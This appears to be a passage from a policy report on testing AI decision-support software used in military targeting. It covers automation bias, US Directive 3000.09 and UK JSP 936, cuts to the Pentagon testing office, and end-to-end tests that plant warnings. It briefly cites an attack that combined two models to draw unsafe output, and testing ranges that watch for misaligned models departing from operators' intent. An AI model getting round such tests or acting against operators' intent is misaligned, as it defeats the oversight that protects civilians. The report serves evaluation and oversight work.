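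Sampling may also explain some of the gap, because neither the Israeli participants nor the soldiers who spoke to journalists were a random sample of the people who approve strikes. The 2,015 participants knew that researchers would study their answers, and may have been more careful than they would be on a night shift. The soldiers were a small group who chose to describe what troubled them.

On this evidence, both sets of findings can be true. Training officers to be sceptical would then do little unless commanders also gave them the time and authority to reject a target.

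These experiments also could not have detected failures in which the display leaves out an option entirely, because every participant saw the aircraft, person or proposed strike on which they had to decide. War on the Rocks (2026) describes one such failure, a "triage trap" in which software chooses which options reach a commander and the commander never sees the rest.

People may also behave differently with language models than with boxes and short recommendations. Defense One reported that researchers at Wharton, a business school, found that people relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". It isn't known whether officers do the same with a fluent assessment of a target, and this can't be inferred from how cadets respond to a one-word aircraft identification.

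### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would use serving officers who review targets for a living, and cases whose correct answers the researchers know. The software should be right about 90 percent of the time, since the doubtful cases are those in which people have learned to expect good advice. Researchers would then vary three things separately:

- The display: a bare recommendation, an accurate score, an inflated score, or a recommendation with its source data.
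- The workload: 20 seconds for each case, or five minutes.
- The instruction: examine the whole case and sign a written reason, or check one specified fact.

The researchers would report approvals of valid and mistaken targets separately. If the inflated score raised wrongful approvals under both instructions, the display would be the cause. If wrongful approvals were high whenever officers had to check only one fact, whatever the screen showed, the instruction would be the main cause. To test for the triage trap, the researchers could leave a few important targets off the list but visible in the raw video, and count how many officers searched the video for targets that weren't listed.

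These combinations make 16 versions of the experiment. Researchers would need about 680 mistaken targets in each version to detect a rise in wrongful approvals from 10 to 15 percent between any two versions, by the usual statistical standards. If one case in ten is a mistake and each officer reviews 200 cases, that means 34 officers per version, or 544 in all. The true number would be higher, because decisions by the same officer tend to resemble one another. Even twice as many officers would be little more than half the number who took part in the Israeli experiments. Getting enough of the officers' time would be harder, since 200 cases take just over an hour at 20 seconds each and two working days at five minutes each.

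## Rules and tests for the assembled system

No developer could run that experiment alone, because the integrator controls the display and the military controls the workload and the instructions. Testing each part separately would not give the same answer. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the model, the agent (a model with its memory, tools and control software) and the deployed system, which also includes the operators and their organisation. It cites an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two models, but less than 3 percent of the time from either model alone.

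| | What it can test | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The bare model's accuracy, calibration and refusals | The instructions, classified data and screens around the model |
| Integrator | Cut-offs, rankings, displays, alerts and the response to a failed data feed | How a tired crew uses the product under orders |
| State | The whole chain, with its own staff, data and procedures | The inside of a model it has bought |

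Only the state can bring all of this together. In the United States and Britain, written rules give defence officials the main duty to test, and the officials pass parts of that duty to companies through contracts.

### Does Directive 3000.09 cover software that only advises?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, contains the main US rules on autonomy. It requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, whatever the procurement route. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators and give them "transparent feedback on system status". But the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that decision support falls outside it.

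It is less clear whether the directive covers Maven. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapon systems that cue potential targets to operators or prioritise selected ones, as long as an operator chooses what to attack. Maven helps with both tasks and can send fire orders to artillery. The directive could apply if Maven and the guns count as one system, but probably doesn't if Maven counts as separate software. A program that only ranks people for later attack, as Lavender reportedly does, would be even easier to exclude from the definition.

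If the directive covered Maven, it would impose duties on testing and interfaces, but it has no rules on cut-offs or confidence displays. A written duty also doesn't guarantee a good display. Aegis appears to fit the directive's definitions because it has an automatic firing mode, yet in 2024 sailors aboard the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg did not know that their IFF had failed.

The gap matters more now that the Pentagon is buying software that does more on its own. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, whose AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues note that the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" in its announcement.

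### A smaller testing office

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, independently checks such promises for the Pentagon. Operational testing examines whether equipment works for real units in realistic conditions, so it is the stage most likely to expose a fault in an integration layer. Under Directive 3000.09, the office also sets standards for collecting data once a weapon is in service.

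Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's testing office in May 2025. He argued that the office performed redundant functions that no law required and that slowed weapons delivery, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, lists 89 authorised civilian posts before the cut, 30 just after it and 45 in January 2026. A letter from lawmakers critical of the cuts, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites the same review for a starting figure of 126. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173, which GAO attributes to several factors. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the remaining staff took on more programmes, some outside their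 expertise.

The office may also not oversee some new software at all. According to the lawmakers' letter, in February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier" procurement route, meant for rapid prototyping and fielding. Staff told GAO they worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. GAO's totals don't show whether Maven is among the 173 programmes. By the end of July, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, so outsiders have lost an easy way to learn what its testers found.

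### Britain's rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) explicitly covers decision support, including object detection for surveillance, logistics planning and developing courses of action. It distinguishes between what staff *must* do and what they *should* do.

| | Directive 3000.09 (weapon systems only) | JSP 936 (includes decision support) |
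|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | Must be readily understandable and show system status | Users must take part in design and testing; models should give understandable measures of uncertainty |
| Thresholds | No specific rule | No specific rule, but staff must define performance targets and should justify design settings |
| Logging | Relevant staff must be able to audit technologies and data sources | Products made with AI must say so; no rule that software record each recommendation or override |
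| Changes | Staff must check that changes have not weakened critical safety features | Staff must test old and new behaviour after an AI update, and performance after major changes to the host system |

The last row matters whenever a command replaces a model. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, 100 of them real targets, with a score cut-off of 0.80. The old model catches 90 targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other objects, so 48 percent of the boxes on the map are right. The new model is better at telling targets from other objects, but it gives everything higher scores. At the same cut-off, it catches 95 targets and wrongly flags 4 percent of the other objects, so only 19 percent of the boxes are right. Raising the cut-off to 0.93 might give 90 targets and about 50 false boxes, so that 64 percent are right. If the cut-off stayed at 0.80, the developer could truthfully report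 that the model had improved even though the officers' map had become much less accurate. Testing the new model with the old cut-off would reveal the problem.

Neither document lists a changed cut-off as a reason to retest, though an official could read the directive's rule on "any further changes" as covering one. Retesting after every adjustment would be impractical, especially if commanders adapt settings to conditions, as CSET recommends. Testers could instead measure results across the range of settings that commanders may use, as the National Physical Laboratory did for the British police software, and require a new test for any setting outside it.

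JSP 936 also requires a supplier that uses third-party software to give compelling arguments that doing so hasn't undermined confidence in the resulting AI. Under such a rule, Palantir would have to answer for how Claude behaves in Maven, although Anthropic trained it. Another provision, on undue influence, is that when AI gives an operator "advice", staff should identify other sources of information and where they came from. In the case of the two Patriot batteries, this might have prompted someone to ask whether their reports were independent.

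The British rules are weaker in practice than the word "must" suggests. The cover note describes them as "the aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that cannot comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the added risk.

In November 2026, the US and China issued statements on human control of AI, and the UN decided to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The statements and the UN decision concern who makes the decision, not what that person is shown. An officer who approves a strike on a school that the screen labels as a naval base would satisfy a requirement for human involvement. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

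### Would the main proposals have caught these faults?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. CSET addresses its advice to commanders and their units. The cases in earlier sections provide a rough test of both recommendations.

| Proposal | Where it could have helped | Where it would have fallen short |
|---|---|---|
| One named person accountable for each engagement (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) | Minab: a commander might have hesitated to bypass the warnings | Gettysburg: accountability would not have shown the crew that the IFF had failed |
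| Careful human review of every AI-generated target (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) | Lavender: checking only the target's sex would have broken the rule | Minab: no AI is known to have generated the target |
| Logs and readable reasoning from the model (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) | Lavender: investigators could trace a lowered cut-off, if the log included it | Gettysburg: the crew needed the information within seconds |
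| Regular certification of units (CSET) | Gettysburg: an exercise with faulty IFF could have exposed the crew's false belief | Lavender: a unit can follow a bad rule perfectly |
| Records of flaws and mistakes (CSET) | British face search: a shared record could have told the regulator about the bias sooner | Patriot: tests had already revealed misclassifications, and developers did not fully fix them |

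A rule for "AI-generated" targets would have missed the Minab strike, the deadliest recent case in the table for which the United States was responsible. It would also give staff a reason to argue about whether a target came from AI, a database or both. Wood and colleagues argue that rules should address particular kinds of system and their uses instead of "AI" in general. A rule for any software that puts a site on a strike list would cover both Maven and the database behind the Minab strike.

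Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose simulated "military ranges" where testers could put systems under time pressure and watch for behaviour that departs from the operators' intent. They intended the ranges for testing misaligned models, but the ranges could also find integration faults if testers cut off data feeds, planted out-of-date records and used real crews.

### Following a warning through the whole system

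An end-to-end test could plant cases with known answers in the source data and record what happens to them at each step. Richard and colleagues describe a similar method for groups of AI agents, in which testers insert faults where one agent hands work to another. They also recommend recording when operators reject advice, and why. Approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when operators approve advice out of habit, and testers can plant mistakes to tell which has happened.

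Suppose testers plant evidence of civilian use in 100 target files. These results are invented.

| Step | Warnings that get this far |
|---|---|
| Testers plant the evidence | 100 |
| The model flags it | 95 |
| The screen shows the flag | 80 |
| An officer opens it | 60 |
| The officer holds the target for checking | 50 |

A test of the model alone would give a score of 95 percent, even though half of the warnings changed nothing. If the later steps stayed the same, raising the model's score to 99 percent would lead to holds on about two more targets. Showing every flag the model raised would add about nine holds, and getting officers to open every flag on the screen would add about 17. The state would learn where to spend its money and whether to ask the developer, the integrator or the command for a repair.

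A team of ten could finish such a test in about three working days. To be 95 percent confident that a system loses fewer than one warning in 100, testers need about 300 planted warnings in a row with no loss. At five minutes each, these take 25 hours of officers' time. If every file contained a planted warning, officers would soon expect one, so testers would have to hide the planted cases among ordinary ones. With nine ordinary cases for each planted one, the test takes 250 hours, or 25 hours for each member of the team.

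Few public documents show how to do this well. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, but did not assess methods for testing whether operators can supervise these systems. Classified programmes may be further ahead.

### The case against heavier testing

Testing can delay software that a commander may need now. In *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that cuts to the testing office could speed up the delivery of weapons, though they feared losing independent oversight. But *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) attributes the slow adoption of many military AI tools partly to uncertainty about testing and requirements. A fixed set of tests that suppliers can prepare for might therefore get software to users sooner.

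Frequent updates are a harder problem. A full trial with serving officers after every update would delay useful repairs, including Central Command's changes to Maven after Minab. It would also miss some changes, because an agent with a lasting memory can change without an update. Richard and colleagues give the example of software that maintains a naval task group's picture of the sea and passes its own inferences to the next watch along with the observations. The next officer cannot tell the inferences from the observations, and the version number has not changed since the test.

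One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system and compare its answers with those of the system in use. This can reveal that behaviour has changed, but somebody must still decide whether the change is an improvement. Officials could also approve a limited range of changes in advance. Automated tests could check small repairs, while a new model, cut-off or approval screen would require another trial with officers.

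The strongest objection to delaying software for testing is that the existing human process also kills people by mistake, and better software would prevent some of those deaths. JSP 936 allows for this argument where AI replaces human decision-making, since staff may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. Suppose a command makes 300 strikes a month and 5 percent hit the wrong target. Software that cuts the error rate to 3 percent would prevent six mistaken strikes a month, so a three-month delay for testing would result in 18 more of them.

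That calculation assumes that the software is better and that the number of strikes stays the same. If faster targeting raises the number to 1,000 a month, the 3 percent error rate produces 30 wrongful strikes instead of 15. A command could limit both risks by first using the new software only for its existing 300 strikes, with planted cases among them to measure the error rate. It could then allow more strikes only if that rate had fallen far enough.
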